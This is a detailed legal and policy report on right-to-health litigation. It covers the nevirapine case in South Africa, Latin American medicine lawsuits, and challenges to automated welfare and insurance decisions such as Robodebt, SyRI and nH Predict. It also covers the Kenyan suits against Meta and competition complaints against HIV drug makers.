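### What changed after the ruling, and what the delay cost

*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of the harm from South Africa's AIDS policy. It compares the number of people who received antiretrovirals between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have reached. Its figures also cover prevention before and after the court's order.

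| Year | Mothers with HIV who got preventive drugs | Feasible level | Adults in need who got treatment | Feasible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | under 3% | 5% | under 3% | 5% |
| 2001 | under 3% | 15% | under 3% | 10% |
| 2002 | under 3% | 25% | under 3% | 20% |
| 2003 | 5% | 35% | 3% | 30% |
| 2004 | 10% | 45% | under 10% | 40% |
| 2005 | under 30% | 55% | 23% | 50% |

Prevention grew at least tenfold in the three years after the ruling, if 2002 is the starting point and the 2005 figure was close to its upper limit. This was still slow given the order to act "without delay". Botswana and Namibia, neighbours with similar epidemics and resources per head, both reached more than 70% of mothers in the same period.

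ESCR-Net reports an estimate that the judgment saved tens of thousands of lives, but gives no method. Figures from Chigwedere and colleagues allow a rough check. They assume 60,000 infant infections a year and take nevirapine to prevent 47% of them. On those assumptions, the coverage that South Africa achieved from 2003 to 2005 prevented at most about 12,700 infections. Not all of these can be attributed to the judgment, because three provinces already had plans to expand. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible over a longer period, since coverage kept rising, but the programme had not reached it by the end of 2005.

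To estimate avoidable deaths, the same researchers took the number of people who died of AIDS each year as the number who had needed treatment, and multiplied it by the gap between feasible and actual coverage. In 2004, for example, 320,000 people died and the gap was 30 percentage points, which gives 96,000 avoidable deaths. The total over the six years is about 334,000. At 6.7 extra years of life per treated patient, a deliberately low figure, that is 2.2 million years of life lost. A similar calculation for babies gives about 35,000 avoidable infections. Each infected baby lost roughly 45 years, because an infected child without treatment lived about three years against a life expectancy of 48. Together, the losses come to 3.8 million years.

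The estimate is weakest in the column of feasible levels, which the researchers had to choose. They assumed a slow start, then faster growth as drug prices fell and donor money arrived, and they stayed well below what Botswana achieved. Lowering the ceiling for adult treatment in 2005 from 50% to 40% reduces the number of avoidable deaths to about 227,000, and raising it to 70% increases the number to about 503,000. Any defensible choice gives a very large number. The economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar total by another method, comparing the country with the Western Cape, which had defied national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports Nattrass's result as 343,000 preventable deaths, though over the longer period from 1999 to 2007.

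Most of these deaths were among adults who needed treatment for their own illness, and the nevirapine case did not directly help them. The applicants had chosen the claim they were most likely to win. The government did not adopt a national treatment plan for adults until 2003, after more protest and without a court order requiring it.

### One patient at a time in Latin America

The most cited review of these lawsuits, by Hans Hogerzeil and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in 2006. They searched for completed cases in low- and middle-income countries in which people had claimed essential medicines as part of the right to health. They found 71 in 12 countries, and the claimants won 59. *Essential Medicines in National Constitutions* cites the 59 cases as evidence that such rights have practical effect. Most of the successes came from Central and Latin America. They usually depended on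 a constitutional right to health, supported by human-rights treaties, a link to the right to life and campaigning organisations. The 83% success rate probably overstates how often claimants won, since researchers find reported victories more easily than unreported defeats.

In the 1999 *Cruz Bermúdez* case, more than 170 people with HIV sued Venezuela's health ministry for antiretrovirals. Earlier claimants had won drugs only for themselves, but this time the Supreme Court ordered the ministry to supply everyone in the country who had HIV and needed treatment. Peru's Constitutional Court gave a narrower order in a case that UNCTAD's *The right to health* dates to 2003. It told the health ministry to add one woman, Azanca Alhelí Meza García, to the patients receiving full treatment.

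Brazil's 1988 constitution made health a right of all and a duty of the state. HIV patients were among the first to sue under it, and in 2000 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Porto Alegre to provide HIV drugs to a patient who could not pay for them. A 1996 law had already promised free antiretrovirals to everyone who needed them. The lawsuits spread from HIV to cancer, rare diseases and diabetes. According to *The Right to Medicines in an Age of Neoliberalism*, tens of thousands of Brazilians a year now ask a court for specific medicines, and they almost always win.

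Colombia has a faster procedure, the *tutela*, a constitutional complaint that anyone can file without a lawyer and a judge must decide within ten days. *How do courts set health policy*, a 2009 study, reports 328,191 health tutelas between 1999 and 2005. Judges granted about 80% of them, but the vast majority settled only the claimant's own dispute, so another patient refused the same drug had to file a new tutela.

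In July 2008 the Colombian Constitutional Court tried to address the cause of these complaints. In judgment T-760 it grouped 22 of them and treated them as the result of a failing health system. Salaried workers and the poor belonged to separate insurance schemes, and the scheme for the poor covered much less. The court ordered the government to merge the two benefit packages, update them regularly and make insurers provide what they already owed, and it kept the case open to monitor progress. Patients kept suing. *The Right to Medicines in an Age of Neoliberalism* puts the total for 1999 to 2014 at 1.3 million cases. Subtracting the earlier count gives an average of more than 100,000 a year after 2005.

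T-760 and the nevirapine order both required a change of policy for everyone affected. The Colombian judges, however, reached their decision using hundreds of thousands of individual cases as evidence of where the system was failing, and they were willing to supervise the changes they ordered.

### Who gains from individual claims

Octávio Ferraz, a Brazilian legal scholar, has been the most prominent critic of individual lawsuits since 2009. He argues that when the health budget is fixed, a judge who orders the state to buy an expensive drug for one person takes money from services for others. The judge sees the patient but never the people who lose those services. Because going to court takes money, knowledge and a lawyer, the people who sue are also likely to be better off than those who lose services. Rights litigation, though justified by equality, would then move public money from the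 poor to the middle class.

Biehl, Socal and Amon (2016) examined who sues, using a systematic sample of 1,262 lawsuits for medicines against the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Most claimants were poor, older people living outside the big cities, and most relied on lawyers paid by the state. Most of the medicines were already on official lists, so many patients were suing for drugs the government had promised but failed to deliver. These findings are good reasons not to dismiss the lawsuits as a middle-class privilege.

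Ferraz replied in a letter that "myth" was the wrong word for the view they had attacked, and that their data did not fully support their conclusions. Biehl, Socal and Amon (2016) defended the study in *On the Heterogeneity and Politics of the Judicialization of Health in Brazil*. Ferraz has a point about the limits of the data, because case files leave out people who did not sue. Rio Grande do Sul is one of the richer states, with an established public defenders' office, and a poor claimant there may still be better placed than someone in the north-east who never reaches a lawyer.

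The finding about poverty doesn't answer the budget objection, since a court order for a poor patient also takes money from other patients. The strength of the objection depends on the drug. An order to supply a listed medicine that has run out only makes the state keep its promise, whereas an order for a costly drug that the health system has rejected changes its priorities. *Universal access to essential medicines as part of the right to health* covers 42 medicine claims in Uruguay, of which patients won 31. Some of the successful claims were for cancer drugs the government had excluded as poor value. Uruguay assigns such cases to courts at random. In October 2015 one appeal court ordered the state to pay for cetuximab, one of the excluded drugs, for a patient with bowel cancer, and less than a month later another appeal court refused a similar claim.

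In Minas Gerais, Brazil's second most populous state, right-to-health lawsuits consumed 9% of the state health budget in 2024, according to *Constitutional claim and the assimilation of recent Supreme Court jurisprudence* (Figueiredo, Castro and Paes-Sousa, 2026). Between 2019 and 2024 the number of suits rose by 37% and the money committed to them by 550%. Drug companies are among those who gain from this litigation, rather than being disciplined by it, because a court that orders the state to buy a named product leaves it little room to bargain over the price.

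### Where Brazil's courts stand now

In September 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court made it much harder to win a medicine that the public health system does not cover. It approved a binding rule on 20 September, whose text appears in TRF3's *Súmula vinculante 61* (2024), and every Brazilian court must follow it. The detailed conditions are in TJRJ's *Direito & Saúde*, a compilation by Rio de Janeiro's state court. As a general rule, judges may no longer order a medicine that is missing from the official lists, whatever it costs. A patient can still get an exception by proving all of the following:

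1. The health service has already refused the medicine.
2. The decision not to list it was unlawful, or nobody has asked for it to be listed, or the official review is overdue.
3. Nothing on the lists can replace it.
4. Randomised trials, systematic reviews or meta-analyses show that it is safe and works.
5. The patient cannot do without it, as a reasoned medical report must explain.
6. The patient cannot afford it.

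The judge must also consult a technical advisory unit where there is one, and cannot rely only on the patient's own doctor. If the patient wins, the judge must notify the authorities so that they can consider adding the drug to the lists for everybody. This step is meant to turn individual victories into policy. A companion ruling caps what the state pays at the official maximum price for government purchases, which should reduce the windfall for sellers.

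The new rules seem to have had a sharp effect in Minas Gerais. Between 2024 and 2025, injunctions for medicines and special diets fell by 55% and final judgments in patients' favour by 53%, according to a preliminary count that Figueiredo and colleagues report. Not every judge has adopted the rules. In 2025 the state's lawyers complained to the Supreme Court 22 times about decisions they thought broke the rules, including some that rested on a prescription alone. In November 2025 a Supreme Court judge held that the rules do not cover a special milk for children with an allergy, because it is not a medicine. Claims for milk, prostheses and other supplies therefore still proceed under the older, looser terms.

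The new conditions are hard on patients with rare diseases, because trials large enough to meet the fourth may not exist. Patients can still sue much more easily for drugs already on the lists. The court has in effect accepted Ferraz's concern about budgets while preserving the kind of claim that Biehl and colleagues found most often.

### The conditions for a successful claim

The winning cases had four things in common, and AI claims are likely to have some of them and lack others.

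A right is *justiciable* if courts will enforce it. South Africa's government did not dispute that courts could enforce the right to health care. The US Constitution contains no general right to health care, so an American patient could not have brought the TAC's case in that form. This matters for AI because the largest Western developers are American, and most of the suits against them are in American courts.

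Constitutional rights mainly bind governments. Colombia allows tutelas against private insurers, but only because they deliver a public service. In the nevirapine judgment, the Constitutional Court of South Africa repeated a remark from *Grootboom* that private parties, too, must not prevent or impair people's access to such rights. Applying constitutional rights between private parties in this way is called *horizontal effect*. It might reach a company whose system wrongly blocked people from care, but it would be much harder to use against a developer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice. A duty not to obstruct also requires much less than the duty to provide that the TAC enforced. A welfare office or public hospital that uses an AI system is a far more natural defendant than the company that built it.

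The judges in the nevirapine case did not have to choose between rival experts, because the national regulator and the World Health Organization had already approved the treatment. Brazil's fourth condition now requires every patient to show something close to this expert agreement. General-purpose chatbots have no equivalent of drug registration, and a claimant who says that one caused a death has to prove the causal link from scratch. The facts can be easier to establish in claims over automated decisions, since anyone can check whether a benefits system miscalculated.

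**It helps if the government can afford the remedy.** Nevirapine was free, while the dialysis in *Soobramoney* was scarce. Some right-to-health claims cost the state almost nothing because they only ask it to remove an obstacle. In 2012, Kenyan patients persuaded the High Court that parts of an anti-counterfeiting law violated the rights to life, dignity and health, and the government had to reconsider them. An order to stop using a faulty automated system could be similarly cheap, at least if the old procedure still exists. If the agency has already dismissed the staff who made the decisions, the judge would have to order it to rehire them, and the government could again argue that it lacks the budget.

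## Rights claims against automated decisions by governments and insurers

Like the HIV cases, rights claims over automated decisions have worked best against governments. The best-known ones come from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, where public bodies used software to work out who owed money, whom to suspect of fraud, or how many hours of care a disabled person should get. The claimants won or got good settlements, but on different legal grounds, and most of the software was far simpler than a modern AI system.

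### Robodebt

Australia's government set up Robodebt in 2015 to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, but Robodebt used the tax office's annual figures. If someone did not supply old payslips, the software divided their income for the year by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and honestly claimed benefits in the second half, the software would show earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen with no work. The agency would then demand its money back, and the recipient would have to prove the agency wrong.

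An average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so the agency had no proof that these debts existed. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a test case that Victoria Legal Aid ran for Deanna Amato. A class action that began the same month sought repayment for everyone affected. It relied on negligence and on unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. That case led to the settlement of more than 751 million Australian dollars. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation, after a royal commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew.

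Australia has no national bill of rights, so the claimants relied on the ordinary rule that an agency can collect only debts that exist in law. This rule made the case easy to win, but it would not help against a harsh calculation that the law permits. Terry Carney, who sat for many years on the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, told Fraser and Stardust that courts can review only whether a government decision was legal, not whether it was a good one. If parliament had written income averaging into the benefits law, the calculated debts would have been much harder to challenge, even though they would have been just as wrong.

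Australian law is also unclear about when an automated output counts as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018) a taxpayer tried to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. A citizen could therefore rely on such a letter even though it did not bind the agency that sent it.

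### SyRI

The Dutch system SyRI let public bodies combine their records on residents and flag people whose data suggested a higher risk of fraud. A coalition of civil-society groups sued the state. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law behind SyRI did not comply with Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence.

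Article 8 allows a government to interfere with privacy if it has a good enough reason and goes no further than that reason justifies. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains that the judges accepted fraud detection as a "pressing social need" but ruled against the government because the law did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. The judges thought a state using new technology with potentially serious consequences had a special responsibility to get this balance right.

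The system's secrecy counted heavily against the government. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it. It also told the court that SyRI only compared existing files and did not learn from them, but the judges could not check this.

The Robodebt claimants each had a false debt to point to, but the coalition did not have to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly accused, because a privacy claim under Article 8 can attack the scheme itself. Article 8 is therefore one of the few grounds that can stop a system before it has done much damage.

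The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. But the ruling concerned one badly drafted law, and the state could try again with more safeguards. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data to fight crime, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Disability care in Idaho and Arkansas

Many disabled Americans get care at home through Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Unlike the Robodebt claimants, they can make a constitutional argument. A US government body may not take away a benefit someone is entitled to without *due process*, which means at least proper notice, reasons and a fair chance to object.

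Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011 many budgets fell, and when people asked why, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued, and the judge made the state hand it over. The formula was a set of weights in a spreadsheet, fitted to past spending by a standard statistical method. The state had discarded much of the underlying data because of errors and had not checked the results properly. In March 2016, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. A settlement then covered about 4,000 people and required the state to develop a new tool.

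Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care people needed. The state then began feeding the answers to a long questionnaire into an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Some severely disabled people lost more than 40% of their care. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented them, found that the software had left out diabetes problems and scored cerebral palsy wrongly.

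In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the courts blocked the system without needing to rule on those errors. Their reason was that the department had not properly told the public, before adopting the system, that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban in 2017, and a trial judge made it permanent the next year. Such a rule-making claim is much easier to prove than a claim that a formula is unfair, because the lawyers need only show what the department published. It also protects people less, since a state can adopt a similar system after giving proper notice. Arkansas had moved to another standardised assessment by 2019.

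### How much depended on simple software

Robodebt used simple division, and the Arkansas algorithm was a fixed set of sorting rules. Idaho's tool came closest to machine learning because a statistical method set its weights, but an expert could still check it line by line. In each case, a lawyer with the formula could run a claimant's details through it and show where the result went wrong.

A large machine-learning model would be much harder to challenge this way. Even with a full copy of the model, a claimant might find no readable reason for the result and would need to run many test cases to show that the model was unreliable. But Article 8 required the Dutch government to justify SyRI, and it lost because it could not do that while hiding how the system worked. A public body that buys a model it cannot explain may therefore lose for that reason alone. Secrecy usually helps a private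 company, because the claimant has to prove the case without the information the company withholds.

### The right to health and AI that decides on care

The Idaho and Arkansas cases were about access to care, but the judges did not apply a right to health. UN experts have discussed AI under that right in general terms. In 2023 Tlaleng Mofokeng, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, published a report on digital technology that set out what states should do but did not judge any particular system.

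None of the leading cases found that an AI system itself violated the right to health. Colombia's Constitutional Court came close in judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge had used ChatGPT while deciding a tutela, a fast constitutional complaint, about fees for an autistic boy's treatment. The Court upheld the boy's right to health, but it examined the use of ChatGPT separately, under due process, because the chatbot had helped a judge and had not refused anyone treatment.

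The right to health care could still apply to automated decisions. If a public hospital in South Africa used AI to ration treatment and the system passed over the most urgent patients, courts would judge the hospital by the same reasonableness standard they used to reject the government's nevirapine policy.

Americans have no such right, as the best-known suit over AI and medical care shows. In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other claimants sued the insurer UnitedHealth. The suit concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The claimants allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, to refuse payment for nursing care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

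The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the remaining claims are for breach of contract and related bad faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. The claimants can sue only for breach of those terms, so the question is whether the company kept its promise, not whether patients got the care they needed. Another insurer could try to avoid such a suit by leaving that promise out of its policy documents.

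Even so, a contract claim has opened up a lot of the company's records. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of discovery to the named patients, and the court refused. The order of 9 March 2026 makes the company hand over documents from 2017 onwards, including:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment;
- the names of the people who developed and approved it;
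- the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth;
- reviews of the tool by the company's internal AI board;
- government investigations into its use of AI on these claims.

The court cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the claimants will not get the tool's source code, data, or underlying medical guidelines, because the judge did not think they were relevant to the claim that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who makes coverage decisions. The claimants may be able to show that staff followed the software without showing that the software was wrong.

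The case is moving slowly. In May 2026 the court reset the timetable, giving the claimants until 14 September to file expert evidence in support of a class action. The *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), filed in July, sought to replace William Hull, a named patient who had died, with his executors. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add the defence that customers cannot recover part of a premium that regulators had approved. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objected that the company had known for months that the claimants wanted their premiums back. An earlier timetable allowed expert evidence for the trial to run until April 2027, so a verdict is unlikely before the middle of that year.

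### Why these claims rarely reach the developer

UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, so patients could demand the tool's development records from the company they were suing. Usually the government or insurer buys its software from another company, whose contract is with that customer, not with the person who loses benefits or care.

Constitutional and human rights widen this gap because they mainly bind states. How far they also bind private companies (known as horizontal effect) varies a great deal.

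| Legal system | Whom the rights bind | What this means for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Government, and private firms only when the law treats them as acting for it | A supplier is at risk mainly if it carries out a government function |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Member states, which must also protect people from some private harms | The claimant sues the state for failing to regulate |
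| Germany | The state; judges also read private law in the light of constitutional rights | The claimant needs an ordinary legal claim first |
| South Africa | Private parties too, where the right and the duty suit them | Mostly a duty not to obstruct access |
| Kenya | "All State organs and all persons" | The claimant can rely on the constitution directly |

Legislation can bind private suppliers that a constitution does not. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives effect to a fundamental right to data protection, applies to companies as well as governments. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German firm that sells credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily, rejecting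 SCHUFA's argument that only the bank decided on the loan. A company that sells risk scores to a welfare office could be in the same position. The maker of a general-purpose model probably would not be, unless it processed the person's data itself.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenya is the best place to test whether constitutional rights can apply directly to a technology company. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes three lawsuits there against Meta, the owner of Facebook. All three concern a centre in Nairobi where a contractor, Sama, employed people to review Facebook posts from across the region.

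The reviewers, known as content moderators, brought two of the suits. Daniel Motaung sued in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and poor mental health support. More than 180 others sued in March 2023, after Meta moved the work to a new contractor, which they say would not hire them. Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ them. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the claimants. One of the judge's reasons was that the moderators worked on Facebook's own software.

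The court also ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care for the moderators. Courts rarely make technology companies responsible for anyone's health care, though this order rested on an employment relationship, which ordinary users of a product do not have.

The moderators have struggled to turn these early wins into money. Settlement talks failed later in 2023. In December, Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi refused to hold Meta in contempt for not paying the moderators' wages as a court had ordered. The judge found that the company had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously", according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go to trial. Judge Nderi was due to rule in them on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. Campaigners were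 still demanding compensation in November, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

The third suit, from December 2022, is closer to the claims against AI developers because it concerns an algorithm's alleged harm to people outside the company. Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post that incited people against him. Meareg, the Amnesty International legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, say that Facebook's algorithm promoted hatred during the war in Tigray. They want Meta to stop promoting such posts, hire enough moderators who speak the relevant languages, and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

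Their petition relies on the rights to life, dignity, equality and privacy, among others. It also relies on the constitution's consumer article, which protects people's health and safety and covers services from private companies. That article may be a more practical way to bring health into a case against an AI developer than the right to health care, because it does not require the company to provide treatment.

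In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to dismiss the petition. It argued that this was really a contract dispute, which Facebook's terms of service assign to American courts, and that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad. The judge refused and referred the case to a bench of at least three judges. The questions for that bench include how far platforms are accountable when their AI contributes to human rights violations, and whether the algorithms treat some regions worse than others by design.

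This ruling was important but preliminary. Kenyan judges strike out a petition only if it is plainly hopeless, so the ruling shows only that the claim is arguable. The judge also relied on the fact that moderators in Nairobi had handled the posts. A developer that merely offers a chatbot to Kenyans over the internet could argue that it made all its decisions elsewhere. That defence would be weaker under the labour court's reasoning, because the judge there was persuaded in 2023 partly by the argument that Meta sold advertising and offered its products in Kenya.

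Some AI developers have had closer links to Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used Sama's Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and abuse to train a filter for ChatGPT. If the "true employer" ruling survives, workers like these could sue the developer as well as the contractor.

Kenya's government may not welcome that. Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026) argues that Kenya's wish for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side. Almost four years after Meareg and the others filed their petition, the next step was a hearing on 12 November 2026 about whether they could add new evidence.

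## Competition and patent law against drug companies, and its reach to AI

Competition law applies directly to private companies, while constitutional rights apply to them unevenly. In 2002 South African campaigners used competition law to challenge antiretroviral prices, and the settlements that followed bound two drug companies more tightly than any other HIV case did. AI companies now also face several competition suits, but the claimants have mostly lost so far.

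### The Hazel Tau complaint

On 19 September 2002 the AIDS Law Project filed a complaint against GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Boehringer Ingelheim with South Africa's Competition Commission, which investigates anti-competitive conduct. Hazel Tau, a woman living openly with HIV, was the first of eleven complainants. The others included the TAC, four health workers and COSATU, a trade union federation with about two million members.

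The complaint was about the prices private patients paid. GSK had cut its prices for governments and charities but charged private buyers about three times as much for lamivudine, one of its main antiretrovirals. Both companies had licensed a South African generic manufacturer, Aspen Pharmacare, but Aspen could not sell to private patients. About 20,000 South Africans were then getting treatment privately, according to *The Price of Life* (Beresford, 2003), the campaigners' own account of the case.

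One of them was Matomela Paul Ngubane, a police officer who joined the complaint in early 2003. His medical scheme paid at most 15,400 rand a year for long-term medicines for him and his family. A year of GSK's combined AZT and lamivudine pill plus Boehringer's nevirapine cost about 14,100 rand. Ngubane died in June 2003, while the Commission was still investigating.

Section 8(a) of the Competition Act bars a dominant firm from charging an excessive price to the detriment of consumers. A firm with at least 45% of a market counts as dominant, so the first dispute was over how to define the market. The complainants offered two definitions. If each drug was its own market, each company had 100% of its market, because patents kept copies out. If the market was a whole class of similar drugs, GSK had 82.4% of sales in its class and Boehringer had 52%.

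The complainants preferred the narrow definition because one antiretroviral cannot simply replace another. HIV patients need at least three drugs at once, and alternatives if the side effects are too severe or the treatment fails. A patent does not always give this much power, because many patented medicines compete with other treatments for the same illness.

### Calculating economic value

The Act calls a price excessive if it is higher than the product's "economic value" and bears no reasonable relation to it. It does not define economic value, and in 2002 no South African tribunal had done so either. The complainants built a method of their own, which for GSK's lamivudine went as follows:

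1. Start with the cheapest generic that met World Health Organization standards, which cost $0.14 a tablet. Treat this as the manufacturing cost, although it already includes the generic maker's profit.
2. Allow for profit (16.2% of the final value, the average for leading drug companies), research (14.85%, the share of revenue GSK said it spent) and a licence fee (14%, the estimated royalty GSK paid for a drug it had not discovered). These add up to 45.05%.
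3. Manufacturing must then make up the other 54.95%. Dividing $0.14 by 0.5495 gives an economic value of about $0.25.
4. Compare this with the private price of $1.02, which is about four times as high.

The results for the four adult medicines, in rand per tablet, were:

| Medicine | Private price | Generic price | Estimated economic value | Price ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZT | 9.70 | 2.59 | 3.76 | 2.58 |
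| Lamivudine | 10.67 | 1.46 | 2.66 | 4.01 |
| AZT and lamivudine combined | 13.33 | 3.81 | 5.94 | 2.24 |
| Nevirapine | 6.00 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.72 |

The complainants said they had deliberately favoured the companies when estimating the overcharge. They allowed GSK its usual research spending on lamivudine, even though another firm had developed the drug. Alex van den Heever, a health economist who gave expert evidence for them, thought the true overcharge was probably larger, partly because public institutions had paid for much of the research.

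The method has a weakness, and correcting it would have helped the companies. The 14.85% research allowance was a share of revenue that GSK earned at high prices, but the complainants applied it to a low price. It comes to under four cents on a $0.25 tablet, compared with about fifteen cents at GSK's actual price of $1.02. However, calculating all three allowances on the actual price raises the economic value of lamivudine only to about $0.60 a tablet, and GSK was still charging 1.7 times that.

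Nobody had settled how far a price could exceed economic value before it became unlawful, and the answer was a matter of judgment. Later cases suggest that the drug companies would have had a real chance of winning. In a dispute over the prices of Sasol, a South African chemicals company, the Competition Appeal Court endorsed comparing price with cost as the main test, but Sasol won.

### The finding and the settlements

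The complainants also asked the Commission to obtain the companies' real research costs and returns. The TAC had failed to get such figures from drug companies during the 2001 court case, but the Commission had the legal power to demand them. This made a complaint to the regulator more useful than an ordinary lawsuit, and cheaper for the patients.

On 16 October 2003 the Competition Commission (2003) announced that both companies had broken the Act in three ways. It found that they had:

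- charged excessive prices;
- denied competitors access to an *essential facility*, which is something that rivals need in order to compete and cannot reasonably build for themselves, in this case the patents;
- engaged in an exclusionary act, meaning conduct that shuts out competitors and does more harm to competition than good.

The original complaint included only the first. The Commission added the other two because the companies had refused to license generic makers on reasonable terms. It planned to ask the Competition Tribunal, the body that decides such cases, to let anyone make the drugs in return for a reasonable royalty. It also wanted a penalty of 10% of the companies' annual antiretroviral sales in South Africa for each year of the abuse.

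The companies denied any abuse but settled in December 2003, before the Tribunal heard the case. Both agreed to license several generic makers, to let them sell to private as well as public buyers, and to charge royalties of no more than 5% of net sales. The licensees could combine the drugs in one pill and export what they made in South Africa to the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. According to the Treatment Action Campaign's *Competition Commission Settlement Agreements Secure Access to Affordable Life-Saving Antiretroviral Medicines* (2003), GSK had previously asked for a royalty of 30% and Boehringer for 15%. GSK would now have four licensees and Boehringer three.

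The settlement gave the campaigners almost exactly what they had asked for five months earlier, when they said they would seriously consider withdrawing their complaint if the companies granted open licences at a royalty of 4 to 5%. It limited the number of licensees, unlike the order the Commission had wanted, but it also covered exports, which a South African tribunal might well have refused to deal with. The companies paid no fine, and the case set no precedent on what counts as an excessive price.

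The complainants had signed their own agreements with the companies, separate from the Commission's. In December 2006 the Competition Appeal Court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers by settling with GSK, because once the Commission had decided that GSK had broken the Act, it had to refer the complaint to the Tribunal. The complainants' agreements remained binding, as their lawyer Jonathan Berger explained in the Mail & Guardian's *Judgement does not affect TAC drug agreement* (2006). The complainants could still take either company to court for breaking its promises, so the case met the third test of discipline, an enforceable duty, without a judgment.

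### What the licences changed

Private pharmacies later began selling generic AZT and lamivudine from Cipla-Medpro, Cipla's South African partner. In its first assessment, published by i-Base, the TAC said that GSK seemed to have complied.

In 2016 the Commission studied the settlement's effect on prices. The OECD's *Excessive Pricing in Pharmaceutical Markets* (2018), which reproduces a note from South Africa, reports that antiretroviral prices fell by more than 11% a year on average between 2000 and 2015, saving about $887 million. The settlement cannot account for all of that, because the period begins three years before it and includes part of the fall that followed Cipla's first offers. From 2004 the government also regulated the prices manufacturers charged private buyers, which reduced medicine prices generally by an estimated 22% in the first year.

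Even so, the causal link is stronger here than in the 2001 case. The settlement allowed generic makers with approved versions of these drugs to sell them to private patients in South Africa under licence, which they could not legally do before. When the government began its treatment programme in 2004, it could buy from several competing suppliers. According to KEI's *SCP25*, the threat of a complaint worked again in 2007, when other drug companies facing excessive-pricing complaints issued licences and prices in government tenders fell.

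### Challenging the patent itself

The Hazel Tau settlement left the patents in place but required the companies to license them to other manufacturers. In other countries, patients and governments challenged patents directly or overrode them.

In Thailand, two people with HIV and the AIDS Access Foundation sued Bristol-Myers Squibb over didanosine (ddI), an antiretroviral. The company's patent application had covered doses of 5 to 100 milligrams, but the patent office granted a patent with no dose limit. This kept the state drug maker from producing ddI tablets even in larger doses. In October 2002 a specialist court in Bangkok ordered the company to restore the limit. It also held that patients had standing to challenge a patent, because a patent can determine whether they get treatment. The company later settled a second suit by giving up the patent.

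*Novartis v India* (2013) concerned Glivec, a leukaemia drug, but the ruling also mattered for HIV because most of the developing world's antiretrovirals came from India. Section 3(d) of India's Patents Act denies a patent to a new form of a known substance unless the new form is significantly more effective. Novartis had applied to patent a crystalline form of imatinib, Glivec's active ingredient, that the body absorbs about 30% better. The Supreme Court held that for a medicine, effectiveness means how well it treats the illness. Better absorption alone did not prove that, so Novartis got no patent. According to the OECD note, a month of generic Glivec cost $166 in India, while the original cost $2,913 in South Africa.

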